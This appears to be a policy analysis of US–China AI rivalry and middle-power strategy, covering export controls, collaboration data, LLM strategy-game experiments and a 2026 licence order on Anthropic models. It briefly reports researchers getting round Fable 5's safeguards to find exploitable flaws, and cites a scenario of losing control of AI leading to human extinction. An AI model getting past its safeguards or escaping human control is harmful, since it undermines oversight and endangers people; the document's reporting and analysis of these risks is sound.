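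None of these questions covers technology sharing. American Compass, a think tank, found most Americans sceptical of sharing technology with China.

Unlike an ordinary poll, a survey that randomly assigns messages can show what changes people's minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an experiment published in 2019, found that most of its messages about an arms race barely changed Americans' preferences. One message reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. People who saw it were also more likely to think that such investment conflicted with cooperation, while other respondents supported investment and cooperation about equally. People can therefore tell a pollster they favour cooperation with China without being willing to give up anything for it. All these surveys asked Americans, so they provide no evidence about whether China would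 hold back too.

### Language models as players

Researchers can run thousands of games cheaply by having language models play them. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), AI agents play a repeated security dilemma in which each side gains from mutual restraint but is tempted to strike first. When the agents knew which round would be the last, every observed game ended in conflict. Adding players raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points compared with the basic game.

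The first result matches the textbook argument about games with a known end. The volunteers in the race experiment followed theory much less closely. The textbook argument probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so the match is weak evidence that governments would behave as the model did.

Results also depend on which AI model is tested. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their payoffs. Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. *AI Arms and Influence* found similar differences among newer models in simulated nuclear crises. A researcher who tested only one company's models could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how hard cooperation is.

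Running more games doesn't solve this problem. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 simulated disputes over Greenland, played by eight models in three languages, but no people played the same game for comparison. The study shows how these models behave, but without that comparison it can't show whether a foreign ministry would act the same way.

The results may matter more directly if governments ask these models for advice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with a rival over limits on autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits, so two ministers facing the same payoffs could get opposite advice if they used different models.

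## What collaboration records, export controls and national models show

In simulated races, volunteers and language models play for payoffs that a researcher invented. Real payoffs are harder to observe, but there is some evidence about them. Publication records suggest what two countries gain by doing research together, American export controls show what can happen when a leader withholds its technology, and national AI programmes show what a country can achieve alone. Each source covers only part of a payoff, usually progress.

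### Papers with authors in both countries

In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) examined 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country where its last author worked, because the last author usually heads the laboratory, and measured impact by citations in the first two years. Joint papers have more authors on average, and the Chinese-led ones come from leading institutions more often than other Chinese papers do, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of collaborating. They therefore compared joint papers only with other papers from the same year, with the same team size and a last author at the same institution.

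AlShebli and colleagues' 2023 preprint gives the numbers. From 2015 to 2018, American-led papers with Chinese co-authors averaged 13.7 citations, against 8.6 for matched papers without them, a gain of 59%. Chinese-led papers averaged 9.5 with American co-authors and 6.2 without, a gain of 55%. The gains changed a lot over time:

| Extra citations for joint papers | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 |
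|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-led, with Chinese co-authors | −17% | −6% | +18% | +58% | +57% |
| Chinese-led, with American co-authors | +116% | +103% | +81% | +52% | +45% |

None of the American differences before 2015 is statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that the two countries "have always been more impactful" together is too strong. China's gain more than halved between 2006 and 2018, while citations to its matched papers without American co-authors more than quadrupled. One would expect this if a follower has less to learn as it catches up.

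The American gain also seems to depend on a few highly cited papers. Judging by the margins of error, citations to the American-led joint papers have a standard deviation of about ten times their average, compared with about twice the average for the Chinese-led ones. A typical American laboratory that took on a Chinese partner may therefore have gained much less than 59%.

### Did collaboration cause the gain?

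Joint papers may be cited more because strong researchers are more likely to find partners abroad. AlShebli and colleagues compared papers by the same last author and still found more citations for the joint ones, so differences between last authors can't fully explain the gap. But the co-authors may be better than average, and a scientist with several ideas may invite a foreign colleague to work on the best one.

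The preprint also tests whether the difficulty of working across a large time difference leads teams to abandon their weaker projects and publish only the good ones. South Korea and Canada are about as far apart in time as China and the United States, yet their joint papers got no more citations than their other papers. But the test included only 169 Canadian-led and 103 Korean-led joint papers, so the margins of error leave room for a gain of about 30%.

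Joint papers may also get more citations because researchers in both countries already know the authors. AlShebli and colleagues repeated the analysis without citations from the lead author's own country and found the same broad pattern. But for an American-led paper, this still counts citations from China, which a Chinese co-author would be most likely to attract. A better check would exclude citations from both countries.

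Joint papers also appear more often at five leading AI conferences, where reviewers do not see the authors' names. This measure avoids the problem with citations, but it compares raw percentages without matching papers by institution or team size. Some of the gain is probably real, though 55% to 59% is better read as an upper estimate.

Even the upper estimate implies a small national benefit. About 6% of each country's AI papers in those years were joint. If all of them had received as few citations as the matched papers, each country would have lost about 3% of the citations to the papers it led. This figure helps estimate the extra gain from combining two countries' know-how, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It does not show how much a country loses by sharing, because citation counts do not measure whether a competitor used the research to win customers. The data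 also end before the rise of large language models, and academic papers were probably a better guide to AI progress then than they are now.

### What each country loses from a break

In the published study's exploratory comparison of partners, the United States gained more from working with China than with any other leading research country, but China's papers with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada had more impact than its papers with the United States. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may have more to lose if the two countries stopped collaborating, because China would keep its best partners.

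CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, subtracted joint papers from the totals of the ten countries that published most between 2010 and 2019, counting all fields, not just AI. When it removed papers written with China, the partner countries lost disproportionately more of their output than China did. But China lost a significant number of highly cited papers when CSET removed all of China's international collaborations. So China's partners may depend on it more for the number of papers they publish, while China depends on foreign partners in general for highly cited ones.

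Subtracting joint papers is a crude way to estimate the loss from ending collaboration. It exaggerates the loss by counting scientists who could not work together as if they would have produced nothing instead. It also understates the loss in another way, because it leaves out the skills that people learn from each other and later use in their own papers.

In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health began investigating hundreds of scientists, mostly over resources they had received from China. AlShebli and colleagues cite a study by Jia and others that found a marked fall in US–China collaboration in the life sciences afterwards. Scientists told Jia's team that the investigations had made them reluctant to start or continue joint projects. This shows that a government can reduce collaboration without banning it. But fewer joint papers doesn't necessarily mean fewer useful results, and evidence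 from the life sciences may not apply well to AI.

Restrictions on migration could have a similar effect. Among AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China, 54% of later papers had an American co-author, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who had not made that move. For scientists who had moved the other way, the figures were 42% and 1.5%. People who move may already have been more interested in working with foreign colleagues, but a gap this large suggests that much of the collaboration depends on personal contacts.

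### Four years of chip controls

The clearest case of a leader withholding technology is the American restriction on chip sales to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States first restricted individual Chinese companies and then, in October 2022, targeted the computing hardware behind frontier AI. The United States added restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

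The controls have never been complete. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a slightly restricted American chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules, so those models don't show what a Chinese company could do without American chips. Other chips arrived illegally. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang denied in a statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

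Chip controls also leave other channels open. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

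This case is therefore evidence only about partial withholding. A complete ban that also covered access to models might have slowed China much more.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), reports a 2.7% performance gap between the two countries' best models. These figures can all be right, because the number of months a 2.7% gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising.

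In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the gap look much smaller. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. But it did much worse in cybersecurity, as British and American government testers found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give these results from that assessment:

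| | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (of 41) in which the model could run any code it chose on the target | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would not get the same results. Even so, the table shows that a country can be level with the leader in one commercially useful skill and far behind in a military one. A government worried about cyberattacks should look at a different lag from one worried about losing software customers.

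### Slowed or spurred?

Events in November 2026 suggest that the controls are slowing Chinese developers. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed the chip controls. The controls are a likely cause, but Woodward and Rogoyski also describe a general shortage of AI chips and memory, which could delay a company in any country.

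One part of the argument that export controls spurred China is that they encouraged Chinese companies to make their own chips. Nvidia's Huang warns that restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese developers and Anthropic competes with them.

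Controls also pushed China towards open models. Jin and colleagues counted how often people copied software projects related to large language models on GitHub, a website where developers copy projects to use or change the code. Around major American policy announcements, each project associated with China gained an extra 0.143 copies a week, compared with 0.012 for each American project. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power.

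Jin and colleagues present this as an association, not proof of cause. The increase amounts to one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and copying code isn't the same as building a better model. The Chinese government had already been supporting open-source software since at least 2015. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, so interest in language models would have jumped around that time anyway.

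Export controls can also both slow and spur China's progress, since they could delay Chinese models for several years while giving China a stronger chip industry later. In Choi and colleagues' model of joint ventures, a ban had both effects, and the slower catch-up outweighed the extra innovation.

Measuring the controls' net effect would require estimating what China would have done without them. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries starts in 2023, after the main controls began, so it doesn't show how far China lagged before then. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, the US government and American AI companies are now clamping down on several of the tactics Chinese developers have relied on, including distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell how much of the change is due to chips.

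Comparing hardware gives a rough idea of how much China makes up by other means. The United States has about seven times as much of the computing capacity added since 2022 as China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year. If computing power were all that mattered and China's best models used a seventh as much of it, they would be 19 to 34 months behind. Their actual lag averages seven months, little more than a third of the lower figure.

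The difference could come from more efficient methods, distillation, published research, smuggled chips or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. China may also use a larger share of its capacity to train its best models. Spillover is therefore only one possible explanation, but the calculation suggests that a follower can get much closer to the leader than its hardware would imply. The follower's payoff when the leader withholds is then also higher than its chip numbers would imply.

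### Nineteen days without Fable

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was a different kind of withholding, because it took away something foreigners were already using. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
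|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use either model; Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
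| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available worldwide again |

The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it received no details of the security concern with the order. Its other models stayed available.

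Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology before this order. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The order cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models, but it required a licence for people from every country. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

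Reddie (2026) reports that the exemption of 26 June covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Bove (2026) confirms that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic wrote on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad.

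To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

### What the June order cost

The case gives some evidence of what a follower loses when the leader refuses to cooperate. In Wu's model, that loss is the time and money India spends seeking help. The June order probably harmed most foreign users much less than a failed national strategy would. They lost access for 5% of a year and could use an older model in the meantime. But an organisation using Mythos to find flaws in its own software might have been left exposed at a bad moment, and companies must now plan for the possibility of a longer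 cut-off.

The interruption hurt the leader too. Anthropic lost all its users of both models, including Americans, which gave the government a reason to settle the matter quickly. If developers build reliable nationality checks, a future order could affect only foreigners. Washington would then have less reason to lift it, so the next interruption may not be as short as this one.

Withholding a model also does little for security if other models can do the same things. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order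 kept little from a foreign attacker who used this method.

One episode cannot show how often a leader will cut off its customers. The United States asked for concessions only from Anthropic, so the order was not a bargaining move against another country. It therefore provides little evidence about what the United States would demand from an ally, or how it would treat a rival, if it used access as a threat.

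### Building a national model

Outside the United States and China, national models have not come close to the frontier. South Korea produces only a small fraction as many notable models as the United States, France's Mistral falls below the computing threshold for a frontier model, and India has yet to build sovereign AI. These are different measures, so they do not rank the three countries precisely. Counts of notable models are also rough. Stanford's index lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models, fewer of each than the South Korean government counts.

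The main obstacle is cost. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest figures, so a national programme of $1 billion would equal about 0.35% of that. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They conclude that most governments can control where a model runs, what data it uses and how people use it, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

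The same rough calculation as for China would put a smaller country about four to seven years behind the leader if its training runs cost a hundredth as much and only spending mattered. The country would have to multiply its budget by eight to 43 over three years to keep that lag from growing. Spillover would shorten the lag, as it seems to have done for China, but it would help less in a country with few engineers and chips of its own.

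The value of a national model also depends on the alternatives, above all the open-weight models that any government can download. A model trained from scratch at home needs an advantage over these, such as better command of a local language or training data that officials can inspect. Otherwise, adapting a downloaded model might be worth more and cost less.

There is some evidence that adapting open-weight models works. Jin and colleagues compared the official releases with versions that other developers had trained further. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. The advantage was greatest for small models, which is useful for countries with few chips. But these were the best of many attempts, so a typical national team should expect a smaller gain.

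A country that relies on open weights still needs hardware to run them, and the United States can also restrict access to that hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and serving users takes more. Nobody can recall the copies a country already has, but it cannot count on new releases, since Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models.

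A national model that is behind the frontier may still have been worth building, because the programme may train engineers, provide a fallback or improve the government's position in negotiations even if few people use the model. Judging the payoff would require data that counts of models and computing operations don't include: what each programme cost, how many customers it won at home and abroad, and what those customers would otherwise have used.

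### Who earns the money

The payoff with the least evidence is how AI income is split between the countries that develop models and those that use them. A developer's revenue is a poor measure of this split because much of the benefit goes to customers. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is giving Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees and building products on it for its clients. Anthropic earns fees from this, and Tata earns whatever its clients pay beyond its costs.

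Suppose a worker produces $20,000 of value a year and uses AI services that cost $1,200 from a foreign developer. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index gives productivity gains of 14% to 50%. A 14% gain would be worth $2,800, of which the developer would get 43% and the worker's country 57%. With a 50% gain, the worker's country would keep 88%. The output and price are invented, and a gain measured on particular tasks may not apply to a whole job. But the example shows that a country can buy all its AI from abroad and still receive most of the benefit.

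How much it keeps depends on competition among developers. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Chinese models add to the pressure on prices. Kimi K3 costs 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios, and ranked above it in a general text comparison. But Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on only five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

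Open-weight models shift even more of the benefit to users, because someone who runs one on their own hardware may pay its developer nothing. Some of that benefit goes to the leading country. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies use Chinese open models in their published work, although American patents rarely mention them. They suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models in legal documents, so patents probably understate how much American businesses gain from these models.

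Investors still expect developers to earn a great deal. Wingrove and Metz put Anthropic's latest valuation at more than $900 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski are more sceptical, arguing that most leading developers have high debts and that nothing reliably stops a competitor from overtaking them. If they are right, low prices could leave most of the gains with users, but only while several suppliers stay in business. If one developer pulled far ahead, or a government restricted the cheaper models, users could face much higher prices.

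## What the models imply for middle powers

A middle power that buys its AI abroad may keep most of the gains, but only while the supplier's government lets it buy. Whether it should also pay for its own model depends on how likely it is to lose access. The numbers in the example below are assumed for illustration.

Suppose access to frontier AI is worth 100 to a country, and foreign suppliers take 20% of that in fees. Access continues with probability *a*, and a country that loses it gets nothing unless it has a home model. A home model is worth 40 and costs 15. A country with both uses the foreign model while it has access and the home model otherwise.

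- Relying on access gives 80*a*.
- Building alone gives 40 − 15 = 25.
- Doing both gives 80*a* + 40(1 − *a*) − 15 = 40*a* + 25.

| Chance of keeping access, *a* | Rely on access | Build alone | Do both | Do both, with five countries splitting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76 | 25 | 63 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 25 | 57 | 69 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 25 | 49 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 25 | 37 | 49 |

Building alone beats relying on foreign AI only when *a*, the chance of keeping access to it, is below about 0.31, and it never beats doing both. A country therefore has no reason to give up foreign AI unless someone forces it to choose between the two. As insurance, a home model is worth building when the chance of losing access, multiplied by the model's value of 40 in that case, exceeds its cost of 15, which means *a* must be below 0.625. If five countries split the cost equally, each pays 3 and the limit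 rises to 0.925.

A country gets the same value from frontier AI whether it relies only on a foreign model or also builds its own, so the claim that AI will be enormously valuable does not by itself justify a home model. The case for a home model depends on how much it would be worth if the country lost access to the better one.

Nobody knows the right value of *a*. The June 2026 licence order cut off foreign users for about 5% of a year. If that happened every year and nothing worse happened, *a* would be 0.95 and even the shared model would not quite be worthwhile. But governments mostly fear a longer interruption.

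The example also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Coordination costs.** If working together costs each of the five countries another 5, the limit for a shared model falls from 0.925 to 0.8.
- **Bargaining power.** Suppose suppliers charge a fifth of what access adds to the country's alternative. A country with a home model then pays 12 instead of 20, and the limit for building one by itself rises from 0.625 to 0.78. A model shared by five would pay even if access were certain.
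- **Retaliation.** At *a* = 0.6, doing both is better than relying by only 1. If the supplier's government disliked the home programme and *a* fell to 0.55 as a result, the country would have done better not to start.
- **Open-weight models.** If adapting a downloaded model cost 2 and gave the country something worth 30, it would be better insurance than the home model at every value of *a*.

### Trading for access

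The most direct way to raise *a* is a deal with the supplier. In the example, a country that relies on access gains 28 if a deal raises *a* from 0.6 to 0.95, but would gain only 1 by building a home model instead.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment as one of four strategies, alongside specialising, sharing and hedging. An aligned country commits fully to American or Chinese technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that aligned from a strong position. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and used its capital and energy to obtain access to advanced models.

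The value of the deal depends on whether the supplier keeps its promise. In the corrected version of Wu's game, a follower that asks for help expects no more than it could get alone. To do better, it needs something the leader would miss. Forethought, a research group, thinks many American allies are in that position, because the United States needs their chips, chipmaking equipment and diplomatic support to beat China. It suggests that they host data centres, use American AI widely and invest in the companies that make it, in return for access on the same commercial terms as American firms. It also says they should be willing to side with China and sell it the chips instead if Washington refused.

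Suppose the United States would gain 10 by cutting off its allies and lose 50 if it could no longer get their chips. The allies' threat to switch sides then deters Washington if it thinks they are more than 20% likely to follow through. Even 20% may be hard to reach, because an ally that switched sides could lose its largest market and its military protection. In return it would get Chinese AI, much of which it can already download for free. The threat would be more believable if China stopped publishing its best models and offered them only to partners.

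A threat also works only on a government that is thinking about its allies. In *The Moonshot*, the researcher Anton Leicht (2026) describes the foreign users who lost access in June as collateral damage of domestic American policy. He still regards access deals and mutual dependence as the best option for now, but doubts that they can bind such a volatile administration. The most serious problem with alignment is that a country can make every concession an alliance requires and still lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with it.

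Chatham House warns that an aligned country may also have to accept its patron's standards and lose access to the rival bloc's technology and markets. It advises governments to put the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending access, and to keep enough expertise to leave. It also tells them to bargain with their assets when they align, which is sensible because a country has less to offer once it has committed. A data centre is a partial exception, since the host keeps physical control of the building.

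### Keeping some capability at home

The case for domestic capability is much stronger for some uses than for others. A country that loses a tool for drafting letters loses only the tool's benefit, but losing a model that its hospitals or air defences depend on could also do damage. Suppose a cut-off causes damage of 60 that a home model would prevent. The home model is then worth 100 in an emergency instead of 40, and would be worth building if the chance of losing access is above 15%. Chatham House similarly recommends securing real independence in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services, and accepting dependence elsewhere. Japan comes fairly close to this, using Nvidia's chips and American cloud services but paying for Japanese-language models for its government.

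A home model is poor insurance, though, if whatever stops the foreign model stops the home model too. Brookings (2026) argues against full self-sufficiency because a few suppliers dominate every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data and models. A government that trains its own model on American chips still depends on the United States. If the home model in the first example worked in only half of the cases where access failed, the chance of losing access would have to be above 75% for the model to be worth building. Chips that a country has already installed keep working, so the home model could still run after the foreign one was cut off, but the country would find it harder over time to replace or expand it.

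Brookings prefers "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies, finds several suppliers and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. Whether more suppliers help depends on why they fail. If two suppliers are each 80% likely to remain available and their failures are unrelated, the country has a 96% chance of keeping at least one. If one government can cut off both, the chance may still be 80%. Events in June provided some evidence for the second case. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment report that the US government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, before it lifted the restrictions on both companies.

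A country that wants unrelated suppliers therefore has to look outside the United States, but Chatham House expects that a government mixing American, European and Chinese products would arouse suspicion in all three places. It thinks this kind of hedging suits rich, technically skilled countries that face no urgent military threat, such as Singapore and Japan.

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should compete instead on how well their governments and economies adapt to frontier AI. In the example, if better use of AI raised the value of access from 100 to 150, a country with *a* = 0.8 would gain 32, whereas building a home model would leave it 7 worse off. Workers who know how to use a foreign model can presumably also get more out of a home-grown or downloaded one. A risk is that wider use deepens dependence. Forethought counts this as an advantage,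 because a supplier loses more revenue when it cuts off a bigger customer. But the government decides whether to cut off access, while the company loses the revenue, so the protection depends on how much influence the company has in Washington.

The value of all this depends on whether a country needs the best AI or just good AI. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates the benefit of using more capable AI from the danger of using less capable AI than other countries do, and treats both as uncertain. The danger matters more to an exporter. A model worth 40 in a domestic tax office might be worth much less to a carmaker whose competitors still had the better one. This also limits the second-mover advantage, since waiting saves a country money only if its industries can manage with less capable AI than their competitors have.

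### Pooling with other middle powers

A fallback looks attractive in the first table because countries share the cost. Brookings argues that middle powers can keep a meaningful choice between the United States and China if they work together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise such cooperation. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for countries to develop advanced AI together.

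Whether countries would pay their share depends partly on who can use the result. With the earlier numbers and *a* = 0.8, the fallback is worth 8 to each of five countries and costs 15 in total.

| Countries that pay | Net gain to each | Gain to a country that does not pay, if anyone can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | – |
| 4 | 4.25 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | −7.0 | 8 |

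If the members publish the model for everyone, each of the five countries would rather let the others pay. The project then survives only when exactly two pay, because it would end if either left. If only members can use the model, a country that stays out gets nothing, so each wants to join as long as at least one other does. A coalition that wants to publish its models will therefore need some way to make members pay other than withholding the model from non-members.

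#### A frontier model for $500 billion

Leicht estimates that a much more ambitious project, a joint model that could compete with the best American ones, would cost $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion of that would buy some three million advanced Nvidia chips and put them into data centres with 5–6 gigawatts of power, and $25 billion would buy existing companies and their teams. Leicht admits that the hardware figures could be well off and claims only the right order of magnitude. Governments would pay most of the early cost and own the resulting company, as European governments once did with Airbus. Leicht says the essay can be read either as a plan or as proof that nobody would ever do it.

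The value of such a project depends heavily on its chance of success. In the example with *a* = 0.8, having its own frontier model would save a country the fee and the risk, so it could pay up to 36 for a share in the project. If the project had only an even chance of reaching the frontier, and left its members with a fallback worth 40 if it failed, the most a country should pay falls to 22. Leicht stresses that well-funded American companies have struggled to keep up, so an even chance may be optimistic.

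The coalition would probably start without some of its most useful potential members. Leicht expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be available, but doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join, given their security ties to the United States. Without those three, the coalition would lack much of the semiconductor industry and a good deal of the talent.

#### Buying members off

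The United States could also break up a coalition by offering members better terms one at a time. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that Washington has more leverage over single countries than over a united bloc, and that European governments distrust each other over debts and permanent transfers. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a column by Gideon Rachman, says smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. A country that relies on the United States for defence can also come under pressure unrelated to AI.

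Suppose the five countries are sharing a fallback and *a* is 0.8, so that each gets 69. If Washington offers one of them a guarantee that raises *a* to 0.95, that country would get 76 by leaving. To prevent this, Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they cannot take back. But a country that had already paid its 3 and couldn't recover it would still get 73 by leaving, so losing the contribution would not be enough to keep it in. It would have to lose more than 7 in total by leaving, which is more than twice its share of the project.

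A coalition that falls apart in this way may still have helped its members, because Washington might have offered nothing without it. But once the coalition is gone, the guarantee has the same weakness as the cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model.

Countries can also pool their purchasing without building a model. Chatham House suggests common procurement standards, which would let them bargain with AI companies as one large customer. This seems a better place to start than a $500 billion laboratory because it costs little, the countries can reserve the terms they win for members, and they would find out whether they can cooperate before much depends on it.

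### Planning for several futures

A strategy that suits one future may be useless in another. Winter-Levy and the two Carnegie colleagues sort possible futures by how fast frontier AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They call fast progress with a large gap "Chokepoint World", in which a few American companies learn to prevent distillation, export controls hold, and national security agencies limit who can use the best systems. The other three combinations are "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

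The premium matters a great deal in the access example. Suppose a country has an open-weight fallback, and an investment would raise its chance of keeping frontier access from 0.7 to 0.95. The investment gains the country 15 if the fallback is worth 20, but only 2.5 if the fallback is worth 70. The speed of AI progress instead affects the value of the home model. If that value of 40 is an average over four years, and fast progress halves the model's usefulness each year, from 40 to 20, 10 and 5, the average falls to about 19. The chance of losing access would then have to reach 80% before the model was worth its cost.

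Policy in Washington and Beijing matters as well as technology. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, describes three cases:

- If both powers lock up their best models, a middle power needs a patron, and has to show that it is useful and can keep secrets.
- If both mainly want to sell AI, it needs only enough income to buy, and can deal with both.
- If the United States restricts its models while China gives its own away, it must choose between expensive access to the frontier and a cheaper alternative that may suddenly prove inadequate.

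Leicht considered the third case the hardest. The June order and open Chinese models such as Kimi K3 make 2026 look more like that case than the other two. But the order lasted less than three weeks and the United States still wants to sell its AI abroad, so the second case remains possible.

#### Is a chokepoint always worth having?

The Carnegie researchers think middle powers would benefit in almost every future from controlling something in the supply chain that the leaders cannot easily replace. The standard example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

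Suppose acquiring such a position costs 8 and gives a country the more secure access described above. The country gains on average if the chance of a large premium is above 44%, but it loses 5.5 if the premium is small. The advice therefore holds whether the premium is large or small only if the position would be profitable as an ordinary business. ASML's is, but a government that subsidised an unprofitable chip factory for leverage would be betting on a large premium.

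Carnegie cites two bets that are now known to have succeeded, Taiwan's investment in semiconductors and China's in electric vehicles. These examples don't show how many similar programmes failed. Chatham House concedes that nobody knows which companies will matter this much in the 2030s. It recommends choosing one or two areas where a country is already strong and screening foreign takeovers. As a warning, it cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind for over $500 million, which it now considers a major strategic loss. That may be right, though DeepMind might not have become so valuable without Google's money and computers.

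### The Vassal's Wager

In the access example, the worst outcome for a country is getting nothing from AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers much worse outcomes. Once AI can do most AI research, it argues, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. Without an international agreement, the superpowers race to superintelligence. Either one of them dominates the world, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks first, or somebody loses control of the AI and humanity dies out.

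A middle power can do little about this on its own, so it may ally itself with a superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs. If each of these had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66%.

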